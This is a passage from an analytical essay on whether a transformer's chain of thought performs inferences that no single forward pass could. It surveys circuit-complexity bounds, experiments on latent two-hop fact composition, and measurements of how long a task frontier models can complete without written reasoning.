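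The next pass must then find which symbol is under the head. Suppose the machine writes X in cell 0 and moves right, writes Y in cell 1 and moves right, and writes Z in cell 2 and moves left. The pass adds up the moves and finds the head at cell 1. It looks for the latest step that began with the head at cell 1, which was the second, and reads off the Y written there. It then applies the machine's rule for the current state and Y, and writes the next token. The whole tape never appears in the text, although the text determines all of it.

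(Attention averages instead of adding, so what the pass actually gets is the head's position divided by the number of tokens so far. Most of the technical work goes into comparing such fractions across different points in the text. The construction needs small changes to standard attention and normalisation. The upper bounds hold with or without them.)

The proof of the space bound formalizes Sloan's argument that the cache makes no difference to a model's output. The simulation in the proof keeps only the written tokens, reruns the network from scratch for each new one, and clears the working memory each time. The proof of the time bound instead stores the keys and values. Each of the $n + t(n)$ passes reads up to $n + t(n)$ of them, which produces the squares in the bound.

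The result depends greatly on how many steps the model may write.

| Steps written | What a log-precision transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | at most TC0 |
| proportional to $\log n$ | at most L in Merrill and Sabharwal's paper, at most TC0 in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey |
| proportional to $n$ | everything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups, and nothing that needs much more than quadratic time |
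| polynomial in $n$ | exactly P |

Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether logarithmically many steps might let a transformer solve the hardest problems in L. Li and colleagues then found a tighter limit, which Kolaitis and Sengupta report in their 2026 survey. If the vocabulary has $k$ tokens, there are $k^{c \log n} = n^{c \log k}$ ways to fill in $c \log n$ steps, which is only a polynomial number. One very wide circuit of fixed depth can try them all at once. It checks whether each token in a sequence is the one the network would have written at that point, and takes its answer from the only sequence that passes. So although this many steps may help a particular network a great deal, any problem a transformer can solve with them is still in TC0.

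Li and colleagues also describe the benefit of longer chains in terms of circuits. With $T$ written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates. In their small example, gate 3 is NOT of input 1, and gate 4 is AND of input 2 and gate 3. Given the inputs 0 and 1, the first pass looks up input 1 and writes 1, and the second looks up input 2 and the token just written, and writes 1 again. The wiring diagram sits in the network's position encodings, the numbers that mark where each token stands, so every input length may need its own network. However deep in the circuit a gate lies, its value goes back in at the bottom of the stack once the model has written it down. (A row of dots would carry no such values.)

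This construction is about as pure a no-verdict case as there could be, because each pass computes only one AND, OR or NOT, yet together the passes can solve any problem in P. The last pass does produce the verdict, since the last gate's value is the answer, but it does no more work than any other pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their upper bounds limit what any transformer can learn, whereas the constructions prove only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. The theorems can therefore support premise 1 directly. Premise 2 says that the chain does derive the conclusion, but the theorems show only that some chain could.

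### Networks trained on serial problems

To see whether training finds such solutions, Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on four problems. The first was to combine a list of rearrangements of five objects, as with the cups. The second was iterated squaring, which means repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by a prime below 1,000. Cryptographers rely on a version of this problem because they know no way to speed it up by doing the squarings in parallel. The third was to evaluate a circuit. The fourth, addition with remainders, was an easy problem for comparison because it lies in TC0. Training ran for up to a million rounds, with 64 new examples in each.

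A network that learns from written steps can do more serial computation, and it also gets more information in training, because its training data include the intermediate results. To separate these two advantages, the experiment included a "hint" condition, in which the networks learned to predict the intermediate results but never received them as input.

On the rearrangements, networks without written steps usually scored about 20%, the same as guessing a number from one to five. Only the networks that wrote steps did well, so the extra information in the hints does not explain the difference. With written steps, a single-layer network was enough for iterated squaring. Networks that wrote steps got credit for an example only if they predicted every step correctly, so the scoring did not inflate their results.

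The results fit the theory, but writing out steps helped more than the theory requires. On the cups problem, fixed depth should limit a network only beyond a length that grows exponentially with its number of layers, so some of the failures at 20% may have occurred because training didn't find a solution the network could express. Writing steps also helped a lot on long inputs in addition with remainders, even though that problem doesn't require serial depth and a shallow network with hints could do it at moderate lengths. Better performance with written steps is therefore weak evidence that a problem can't be solved in a single pass.

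### A limit that needs no conjecture

The case of the cups assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit without any such assumption. The problem it uses is a chain of lookups. The prompt gives a series of functions as tables and ends with a query. To answer, the model has to look up a value in one table, use the result to look up a value in the next, and so on. The tables appear in the reverse of the order in which the model needs them.

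The method comes from communication complexity. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) had already applied it to the simplest case, a single layer that has to compute $f(g(x))$. In the proof, Faye knows $f$, Grace knows $g$ and Xavier knows $x$. If the layer could do the task, the three of them could use it to find the answer while exchanging fewer bits than the task requires.

Chen and colleagues extend this to many layers by placing a line of players along the prompt, each with one table. Each layer is one round of messages. A position can draw only on earlier positions, so the player with the first table gets no information about the later players' tables and cannot work out which entry will matter. Message size depends on the network's width, given by the number $H$ of attention heads (parts of a layer that each do their own attention), the length $d$ of the vectors each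 head uses, and the number $p$ of bits per number. After $L$ rounds, the last player still cannot distinguish many versions of the first table that require different answers.

The theorem says that a transformer with $L$ layers cannot compose $L$ functions in this way if

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}.$$

One more layer is enough to solve the problem, even in a small network, and so is a single layer if the network can write $L$ steps. A chain of very shallow passes therefore completes a task that a single pass of a deeper network does not, and this result doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

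However, as $L$ grows, $n^{2^{-4L}}$ becomes tiny unless the prompt is extremely long. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates that for Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the theorem would guarantee failure only for prompts of at least about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens, more than any physical computer could store.

The same model scored 23% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, when it had to answer directly, and 91% when it could write steps. Those prompts run to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, so the theorem cannot explain the difference. Kurtulush treats the bound as an illustration of a mechanism, and argues that lack of serial depth hurts models even on prompts far too short for the proof to apply. That may well be right, but it is an empirical claim that the mathematics does not establish.

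### Why two-hop questions are out of reach of these theorems

By all these standards, the question about "Imagine" is easy. It takes two lookups in sequence, however long the prompt is, and a circuit of fixed depth can do any fixed number of lookups. Chen and colleagues' construction composes two functions in three layers, and current models have dozens. Their theorem also concerns tables in the prompt, whereas a model answers the question about "Imagine" from facts stored in its weights.

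Complexity theory therefore doesn't explain why a model fails a two-hop question. If the network stores the two facts in the wrong order, its training is at fault, and a network of the same design could store them in a convenient order and answer at once. The stronger reading of premise 1 is then true of the trained weights at most, and false of the design. For the design itself to prevent the answer, we need a problem like the cups, with lists of swaps that keep getting longer.

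### The serial depth of actual models

The theorems describe how depth behaves as inputs grow without limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure the opaque serial depth of real networks, which is the longest run of computing steps between points that people can read, such as written tokens. They count one step for each simple operation on at most two numbers. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, because two of the three additions can happen at the same time.

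For the smallest of the Gemma 3 models they studied, with about a billion parameters, the depth is at most $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ on a text of $T$ tokens. At the longest text the model accepts, that comes to 4,490. For the largest, with 27 billion parameters, it comes to 11,662. The formula is the TC0 proof with its constants filled in. The layers contribute a fixed amount, and doubling the length of the text adds just eight steps. (It adds any at all only because gates with two inputs need more rounds to combine more numbers.)

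These are upper limits, and a cleverer circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps. But they at least let us apply the stronger reading of premise 1 to a real model. If cryptographers are right about repeated squaring, nobody can do 20,000 successive squarings in fewer than roughly 20,000 serial steps when the modulus is a suitable product of two large secret primes. A single pass of Gemma 3 27B, limited to 11,662 serial steps, would then be too shallow. Very few of the questions that people ask a model, however, need anywhere near that many steps in a row.

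Sheffield and colleagues find that across standard models with public weights, depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly from one generation to the next. A change of design can alter it dramatically, however. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds, instead of writing one token at a time. Between rounds, DiffusionGemma carries forward the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the embeddings of the tokens it might put there (embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens at the input to the first layer).

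If nobody can read those vectors, DiffusionGemma's depth is at most 608,016, which is 28.6 times the figure of 21,235 for the standard Gemma 4 model on which it is based. If people can read them, the depth falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times as much. Engels and colleagues favour the lower figure. They cut each vector down to the eight likeliest tokens and found that the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. (The higher figure also assumes all 48 rounds, and the model usually stops after 12 to 16.)

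Sheffield and colleagues use a stricter standard: a break in the path counts only if the model passes on ordinary tokens, with the meanings they had when the model learned to predict text. They explicitly exclude adding several tokens' embeddings together and feeding the result back in. DiffusionGemma's vectors are weighted sums of this kind, so the higher figure seems right by their standard.

This disagreement is important for people who want to monitor a model's reasoning, but it matters less for whether a chain can make an inference. A committee that kept its minutes in cipher would reach the same judgements, and those judgements would be just as much its own. Similarly, if 48 rounds of revision amount to one inference, they do so whether or not anyone can read what passes between them.

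### Whether the theorems prove too much

A laptop's processor can do only a small, shallow piece of work in one tick of its clock. Given enough ticks and memory, it can solve any problem in P. When it sorts a long spreadsheet, the series of ticks does something that we could prove no single tick can do, yet nobody thinks the series has a belief about the order of the rows. If the theorems about transformers showed that a chain holds attitudes of its own, similar theorems would show the same for any computer running a program.

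The problem also arises for the parts of a chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues picture a response as a single large circuit, in which a chain completes computations that no single pass completes. The same is true of a pass and its layers, and of a layer and its gates. If that were enough for a chain to make inferences of its own, then passes, layers and even pairs of gates would make inferences of their own too, and Premise 3 would be true of chains only because it was true of nearly everything.

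A defender of the argument should concede that difficulty is not evidence of a mind. The theorems bear only on premise 1. They help locate an inference if we have other reasons to think there is one. Suppose the right account of inference implies that something worked out the final order of the cups from the list of swaps. If the list is long enough and TC0 differs from NC1, the prompt run did not do this by itself. With the laptop, we may have no reason to say that anything made an inference, and in that case a proof about clock ticks does not help us locate one.

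Unlike a single tick, which only changes a few stored bits, a pass takes in a question and gives a token that may be a true or false answer to it. The pass is therefore a candidate for having drawn the conclusion, and it makes sense to ask whether the pass or the chain did so.

I think this reply works, but it makes the theorems much less important than they first appear. All the support for attributing an attitude to the chain now has to come from the account of inference.

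A chain of a thousand passes is no better a candidate for holding attitudes of its own than a chain of five. The theorems don't cover two-hop questions, but such a question could serve just as well as the cups if experiments showed that no single pass had combined the two facts.

The reply also leaves open that something other than the chain holds the attitudes. One candidate is the last pass, which in the cup problem reads the arrangement after 999 swaps and applies one more. The theorems limit what a pass can work out from the list alone, but this pass also has the notes, so the theorems don't rule out that it holds the answer. Another candidate is the network, whose weights are the same in every pass. When the laptop finishes sorting, people say that the computer sorted the spreadsheet, meaning the machine that was there at every tick, not the series of ticks.

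## Experiments with invented facts

No theorem rules out answering a two-hop question in a single pass, so experiments have to settle whether models can do it. Real facts are poorly suited to these experiments, because a model that answers "Yoko Ono" at once may have memorized the answer or guessed it from words that often appear together. Nobody can search a large model's training text thoroughly enough to find out. Deleting part of the question, as Biran and colleagues do, doesn't detect an answer the model has memorized for the whole question.

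Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing facts. If they make up a woman, her husband and the town where he was born, no earlier document mentions them. The experimenters also control which sentences the model learns from, so they can make sure that none mentions both the woman and the town. If the model then names the town when asked where the woman's husband was born, it must have combined the two facts. Failure is also informative, because the experimenters can check that the model knows each fact and can combine them in writing.

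### Russ, Hay and Showing

Balesni and colleagues generated 693 triplets, each made up of a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one triplet, Russ's spouse is Hay, who was born in Showing. The researchers taught the triplets to four models (Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) by fine-tuning, which is further training after a model's initial training on a huge body of text (pretraining).

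| | Single facts | Two-hop question, answered in steps | Two-hop question, answered at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 demonstrated triplets | training | training | training |
| 243 held-out triplets | training | test | test |

The demonstrated triplets were included so that training would favor a general way of combining facts. For the held-out triplets, the models were trained only on the separate facts. Each question and answer came in 30 wordings, for a total of 68,580 training pairs.

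All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could write that Russ's spouse is Hay before naming the city. All four scored at chance when they had to name the city immediately.

A model that scores at chance could still often rank the right city second or third. To check for this, Balesni and colleagues measured the Llama and Qwen models' loss, which is lower when a model gives the right answer more probability. They then shuffled the answers among the questions and measured the loss again. The two losses stayed nearly identical throughout training. So when asked where Russ's spouse was born, the models on average gave the correct city, Showing, no more probability than the birthplace of somebody else's spouse.

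When Balesni and colleagues left the worked examples out of Llama's training, the model could still recall the individual facts but did much worse at combining them when it wrote out the steps. Its answers without written steps stayed at chance whatever mixture of examples it was trained on.

### Two remedies that failed

Accuracy at chance level suggests that the network isn't failing only because it stores the two facts in the wrong order, with birthplaces in earlier layers than spouses. If it stored facts at random depths, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and Balesni and colleagues point out that accuracy should then be around 50%.

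They tested the idea anyway. They taught Llama the spouses by changing only its layers up to the 12th, and the birthplaces by changing only layers 12 to 24. Then they trained all the layers on the two-hop questions, and went through the whole cycle twice. The loss on immediate answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance. (Training in stages also harmed the model's recall and its written composition, so this is not a perfectly clean test.)

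The other remedy rewarded the network during training if the vector in its tenth block represented the bridge entity at the end of the phrase describing it. At the end of "Russ's spouse", for example, the vector had to represent Hay. In one version, the network's output layer had to be able to read the name "Hay" from the vector. In the other, the vector had to resemble the one that represents "Hay" when the name enters the network as text. Llama learned to do this for the triplets in the two-hop training questions but not for the held-out ones, and its immediate answers did not improve. Balesni and colleagues note that even a network that learned this fully would have had no direct incentive to use Hay to look up the city.

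### When one pass succeeds

The same kind of model can combine two facts in one pass if it learned one of them in pretraining. In a further experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B Instruct only the first fact of each pair, which was invented, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language or when it came out, without naming it. The model had to supply the second fact from pretraining, and it saw no two-hop examples.

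Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out steps. Neither memory nor co-occurrence can explain these correct answers, since no text had connected Nadia Hassan-Virtanen with Scala's creator. Balesni and colleagues call the result definitive evidence that models can combine facts without writing out the steps, which seems right. But the model failed on most of the questions for which it could recall both facts, and its success varied a lot with the type of fact.

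Llama also answered some held-out questions without writing out steps when each fine-tuning document contained both of the invented facts a question required, such as Russ's marriage to Hay and then Hay's birthplace, Showing. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model may simply learn to go from Russ to Showing because both names appear in the same document. It would then have memorized an association, which the invented facts were meant to rule out. When facts about ten other triplets came between the two, accuracy fell back to chance, although the loss remained a little better than chance.

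Facts in the prompt are a better test because the model can't have memorized them beforehand. Balesni and colleagues listed the facts of eleven triplets in random order, asked about one triplet, and again got some correct immediate answers without fine-tuning. Newer models do this easily. *ImplicitHop* (2026) reports that every model it tested combined two facts from the prompt 100% of the time, compared with 37–64% for facts from memory.

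Balesni and colleagues suspect that where a fact came from matters because the bridge entity has to play two incompatible roles. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the network to produce "Hay" as an output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it what to do when "Hay" appears in the input text. To answer immediately, the network must use its own half-finished output as if it were an input, and training on single facts doesn't make the two alike.

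In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested models on edited facts about known entities. For instance, a model learns that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and then has to name the head of state of her country. After ordinary fine-tuning, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered about 30% of such questions correctly. Before the edits, they had answered 51–54% of the same questions correctly, based on the original facts.

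Shi then replaced the vector that the edited model forms at "the country she is a citizen of" with the one that the unedited model forms when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. This raised the Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions from at most 28% to about 54%. The second lookup was working, but it had been getting the wrong input. Shi therefore added a term to the training that pulls the edited model's vector towards the unedited model's. The three models then got 62–71% right, more than with their original knowledge, without seeing any two-hop questions in training. The two bridge rewards that Balesni and colleagues had tried did no better than ordinary fine-tuning in Shi's tests either.

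Shi's method cannot be applied directly to Russ and Hay, because it copies how a model already processes "Japan", and before fine-tuning no model had any information about Hay. But the method shows that changing how a model learns a fact can fix many failures, without changing the network's design or training the model to combine facts.

### Networks trained from scratch

Fine-tuning adds facts to a network that pretraining has already shaped, and nobody knows exactly what text the pretraining included. Some researchers therefore train small transformers from scratch on facts about an invented world. The standard set-up comes from a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks on single facts and on two-hop combinations of some of those facts. They continued training long after the networks had fitted the training examples. Eventually the networks began to answer new two-hop questions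 correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking, but only for entities that had already appeared in training combinations.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to longer questions. Its larger invented world has 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The people are divided into five tiers of 100, and each relation links a person to someone in the next tier. A network of the smallest GPT-2 design learned all the individual facts and a sample of questions that combine them, such as "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?" It then had to answer new questions in one pass.

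The model succeeded at two, three and four hops when it was trained on enough examples. The table lists the smallest training sets that worked among those Yao and colleagues tried, and the number of questions possible in their invented world.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 1/4 |
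| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1/8 |

With half as many examples, accuracy was about 5% at three hops and 6% at four. Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. They attribute this mainly to the number of ways to combine relations. When every four-hop question began with the same two relations, 20,000 examples were enough again. Starting with short questions and moving on to longer ones reduced the requirement but didn't remove it. The number of layers a network needs also grows, but only in proportion to the number of hops, because the network works through the bridge entities one after another in successive layers.

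Network size cannot explain why a small transformer can learn to combine separately learned facts in one pass when much larger models failed to do so with Russ and Hay. A more promising explanation is that the new questions in Yao and colleagues' test were new only as combinations. A typical second fact had already appeared in about ten of the two-hop training questions, whereas the fact that Hay was born in Showing had appeared in none.

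In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated this factor. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts of an invented world but used only some of those facts in two-hop training questions. They then tested it on four kinds of new questions.

| First fact used in two-hop training | Second fact used in two-hop training | Accuracy on new questions |
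|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | eventually perfect |
| no | yes | improves late in training |
| yes | no | near chance |
| no | no | near chance |

The difference comes from the second fact. When the network learns a single fact, such as Hay's birthplace, its lower layers can work out the answer, and its upper layers only have to convert it into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers are used to identify Hay, so the upper layers have to look up the birthplace. Training never required them to do this for a fact that appeared only on its own.

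Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training the upper layers further on the neglected single facts, presented as internal vectors instead of words. This training included no two-hop questions, yet accuracy rose substantially on the kinds the model had failed. They also trained a looped network, in which the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so the upper half can look up whatever the lower half learns to look up. This network succeeded on all four kinds of question.

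The held-out triplets of Balesni and colleagues belong in the last row of the table, since neither of their facts was used in a two-hop training question. That would explain the chance-level result without assuming a general inability to combine facts. It might also explain the partial success with Scala. Pretraining text contains many sentences that refer to one thing through another, and some of them may have trained the network to use facts about Scala when the word "Scala" was missing. This is a conjecture, because nobody has counted such sentences.

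Researchers have also tested the pattern in ordinary English. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) uses invented biographies of people with friends and enemies. Its models learn single facts about everyone but get two-hop examples about only part of the population. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) report that the limit found by Wang and colleagues also holds for natural-language biographies.

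Most studies of this kind train a network only on the answer to each question, whereas language models learn to predict every word. Zhang and Chen trained a standard eight-layer transformer both ways. They built two separate worlds of 500 entities and 5,000 facts each. Their networks learned all the facts of both worlds but saw two-hop sentences from only one. On two-hop questions about the other world, the transformer never got more than 1.2% right with either kind of training. A plain looped network did no better, but they gave it only two or four two-hop sentences per single fact, and looped networks in other studies have needed about seven or more.

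They then designed looped networks, called Baton, that did succeed. A Baton network runs the same four layers twice. After the first run, it converts its prediction of the bridge entity into an average of the input word vectors, weighted by each word's predicted probability, and the second run can read this average. When trained on answers alone, two of the three versions got 98–100% right on the other world.

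The form of the message was crucial. Zhang and Chen changed one of the successful versions so that it passed on its internal vector directly, without converting it into word vectors. The first run still identified the right bridge entity (the equivalent of "Hay") at least 99.9% of the time, but the network almost never gave the right final answer. This is close to what Balesni and colleagues suspected, and it suggests that writing the step helps because "Hay" then enters the network in the same form as when the network learned where Hay was born.

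Even the best Baton version did not keep its ability when it was trained on every word. In six training runs, its accuracy on the other world peaked at between 50% and 98% and ended at between 14% and 86%. The networks retained all the single facts and still found the bridge entity in nearly all cases, but the second lookup got worse. Zhang and Chen could not find the mechanism. Ordinary pretraining may similarly work against latent composition in full-size models, even those able to learn it, but this is only a possibility because their networks are tiny and their world has one sentence pattern.

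Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of filtered web text. One of his tests puts invented facts in the prompt. Three sentences each give a person's birth year, and three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model must then give the birth year of one of the second three people. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

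Almost every model stayed within five points of that figure. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, the score expected from following the link a quarter of the time and otherwise guessing. Mixing in 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage. Every model found the birth year at least 99% of the time when a short prompt stated it directly, with no unrelated text.

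A model therefore also has to learn to combine two facts from the prompt, and it learns very little of this from a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-hop examples early in pretraining. He tested models straight after pretraining, which may partly explain why the models in *ImplicitHop* do so much better.

### How far this supports premise 1

The question about Russ's spouse is the clearest example of premise 1, that no pass derives the conclusion from the premises. Suppose the model writes that Russ's spouse, Hay, was born in Showing. The prompt run probably did not work out the city in advance, because the same network did no better than chance when it had to name the city immediately. The run that writes "Showing" comes just after the words "Hay, was born in", so it needs only one fact, in the form the model learned in training. The model combines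 the two facts by writing Hay's name in one run and using it in a later one.

A model that answers at chance may still complete part of the inference internally. In the networks of Zhang and colleagues, the lower layers found the bridge entity even for questions that the network got wrong. The prompt run may likewise have got as far as Hay, but that would be only half of the derivation, so it wouldn't refute premise 1. The comparison between written and immediate answers also doesn't establish that the word "Hay" is responsible for the improvement, since a model that writes steps gets extra passes as well as extra words. Testing that requires experiments that alter the steps.

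The evidence here is against the stronger reading of premise 1, that no pass of the network could have derived the conclusion. Llama 3 8B combined an invented fact with a real one in a single pass, and a much smaller transformer answered four-hop questions after training on two million examples. The models failed in the case of Russ and Hay because of how they had learned the two facts.

The weaker reading is enough for the argument about chains. A navigation team finds the ship's position together, even if one of the sailors could have learned to do the whole job alone. But on this reading, oddly, Premise 1 may be true of only one of two models that write exactly the same text. Suppose both write "Hay" and then "Showing", but the prompt run could already have named the city in the first model and not in the second. Premise 1 may then be true only of the second. A change in training could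 move a model from one group to the other without altering anything it writes. We therefore cannot tell from the text of a chain of thought whether any single pass had already drawn the conclusion.

Both situations are probably common for questions that people actually ask. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested Llama 3 models on a mix of real facts, word puzzles and sums. The model with 1 billion parameters failed to combine two steps at once in 72% of the cases where it could do each step separately, and the model with 405 billion failed in 39%.

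## Tests of deployed models that must answer at once

The failure rates of 72% and 39% that Khandelwal and Pavlick found in Llama 3 models measure the compositionality gap, which is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it knows both facts. Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 and found the gap in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using questions about celebrities, such as who won the Masters golf tournament in the year a star was born. But a model may be able to answer questions about real people without combining the two facts, if its training text mentions the person and the answer together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, searched a large public collection of training text and found that for 85% of the celebrity questions, the celebrity and the answer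 appeared together in at least one document.

Yang and colleagues built a test that makes this less likely. It has 7,232 questions, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. The person and the answer never appear in the same document in a collection of about 4.8 billion. For each model, they also excluded questions that it answered correctly without the person's name, or for which it wrote the middle term before the answer. Their measure, latent composability, is the share of remaining questions that a model answers correctly, counting only those for which it can correctly state both facts needed.

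| | Middle term is a country | Middle term is a year | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low because the intermediate answer is a year in 6,975 of the questions and a country in only 166. When GPT-4o could write out the steps, it combined the facts 92.8% of the time.

Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well with countries because pretraining text often combines facts about them. That fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that small networks could use a fact as the second step only if training had already required them to use it that way.

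Their most direct evidence comes from OLMo 7B, a small model whose training text and its order are public. At some point in training, OLMo could recall both facts for 110 usable questions, and it combined them at once for 13. In 12 of those 13 cases, it learned the single facts first and began to answer the two-hop question later, although no training sequence had contained both the person and the answer. Deployed models can therefore learn some latent composition from ordinary pretraining, but it was rare in this model.

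### Two, three and four hops

Where Balesni and colleagues invented their facts, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used real ones but tried to make the combinations so odd that no model would have memorized them. One of his examples asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.)

Each question starts with a whole number that the model must recall, such as an age at death, an atomic number or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. The model must then use that number to identify an element, the state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of an award in 1900 plus that many years. Longer questions continue to the state's flower or the day of the month on which the winner was born.

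To prevent guessing, Greenblatt used types of question with many possible answers. A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%, and the same holds for the values in the middle of the chain. He also avoided phrases that a model might recognise as a name. For example, "the 17th US president" is used so often for Andrew Johnson that asking for the 17th US president's birthday would really involve only one hop.

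| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% | near chance |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% | near chance |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% | near chance |

The prompts for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro included a count from 1 to 300 after the question, which raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. The models did not write the count themselves, so each answer still came from a single pass over the prompt.

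Missing knowledge doesn't explain the low scores. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Models also did better when they had to look up several facts and add them together than when they had to look up the same number in sequence, so the sequence seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Memory matters too, since Opus 4.5 got every two-hop and three-hop question right, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones, when the prompt listed all the relevant facts in tables and repeated the problem.

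The score for Gemini 3 Pro may be inflated, because Google does not let users switch off the model's reasoning. To get immediate answers, Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply himself and showed it 20 examples of immediate answers. He marked a response wrong if it came back with any reasoning. But he accessed the model through an intermediary service, OpenRouter, so it could still have reasoned without the reasoning reaching him. He estimates a little under a 10% chance that something like this greatly inflated the score. Gemini's failure at four hops is evidence against this, since hidden reasoning should have helped there too.

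Later models are not always better at this, since Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Scores also depend on which facts a test uses. On a set of two-hop questions with better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose to 52% while Gemini's fell to 53%.

### How long a task one pass can do

Counting hops works only for questions made of separate lookups. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought), use a measure that also covers other kinds of task. The post summarises *Think Fast*, a June 2026 study by a larger team that included Greenblatt. The team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and several other areas. The models could not write any reasoning before their answers.

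A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it gets right half the time. To find it, Ward and colleagues fit a curve that relates the chance of success $p$ to the time $t$ a person needs:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \ln t + b)}}$$

The slope $a$ is negative if longer tasks are harder. The curve passes through one half where $\ln t = -b/a$, so the horizon is $e^{-b/a}$. The team took human completion times from records for some benchmarks, from small trials it ran for others, and from estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest.

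GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. Some of the benchmarks test factual recall, so the figure partly reflects what the models remember.

Ward and colleagues also measured each question by the amount of writing it takes. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing, try each question eight times, and took the smallest number of reasoning tokens in any successful attempt. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens, with a doubling time of 437 days (341 to 571). The token count bears more directly on the argument about chains than the human times do. Each token takes a pass, so where the answer is a single token, one pass of GPT-5.5 can reach, about half the time, an answer for which o3-mini needed a chain of roughly 1,500 passes. (The passes aren't equal,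 since the models differ, and o3-mini may well write more than it needs to.)

Models allowed to write out their steps seem to have improved faster. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported a doubling time of 182 days for such models. They used software tasks in which the model acts over many steps, while Ward and colleagues used mostly short questions from many fields. The difference between the two rates therefore doesn't measure how much writing out steps helps. Ward and colleagues note that the trends separate after GPT-4, and they attribute most of the later gains to written reasoning.

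### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5.5's three minutes did not remain the highest figure for long. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on 37 of the same benchmarks for OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026. The table gives a few of the scores, all obtained without written reasoning.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ten lookups in a row | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
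| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which makes its time horizon hard to estimate. The suite has too few long tasks that Astra fails, so the slope $a$ is close to zero and a small change in the data changes $-b/a$ a lot. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted horizon is 2.5 hours, but the 95% interval has a lower bound of 13 minutes and no upper bound.

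To get a usable number, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The horizon fell to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The team's guess is 15 to 40 minutes. One reader objected that Astra might succeed on many real tasks of two to four hours, and preferred to say only that the horizon is probably above eight minutes. This conclusion is safer because the upper limit of an hour comes almost entirely from the assumed failures on the imaginary benchmarks.

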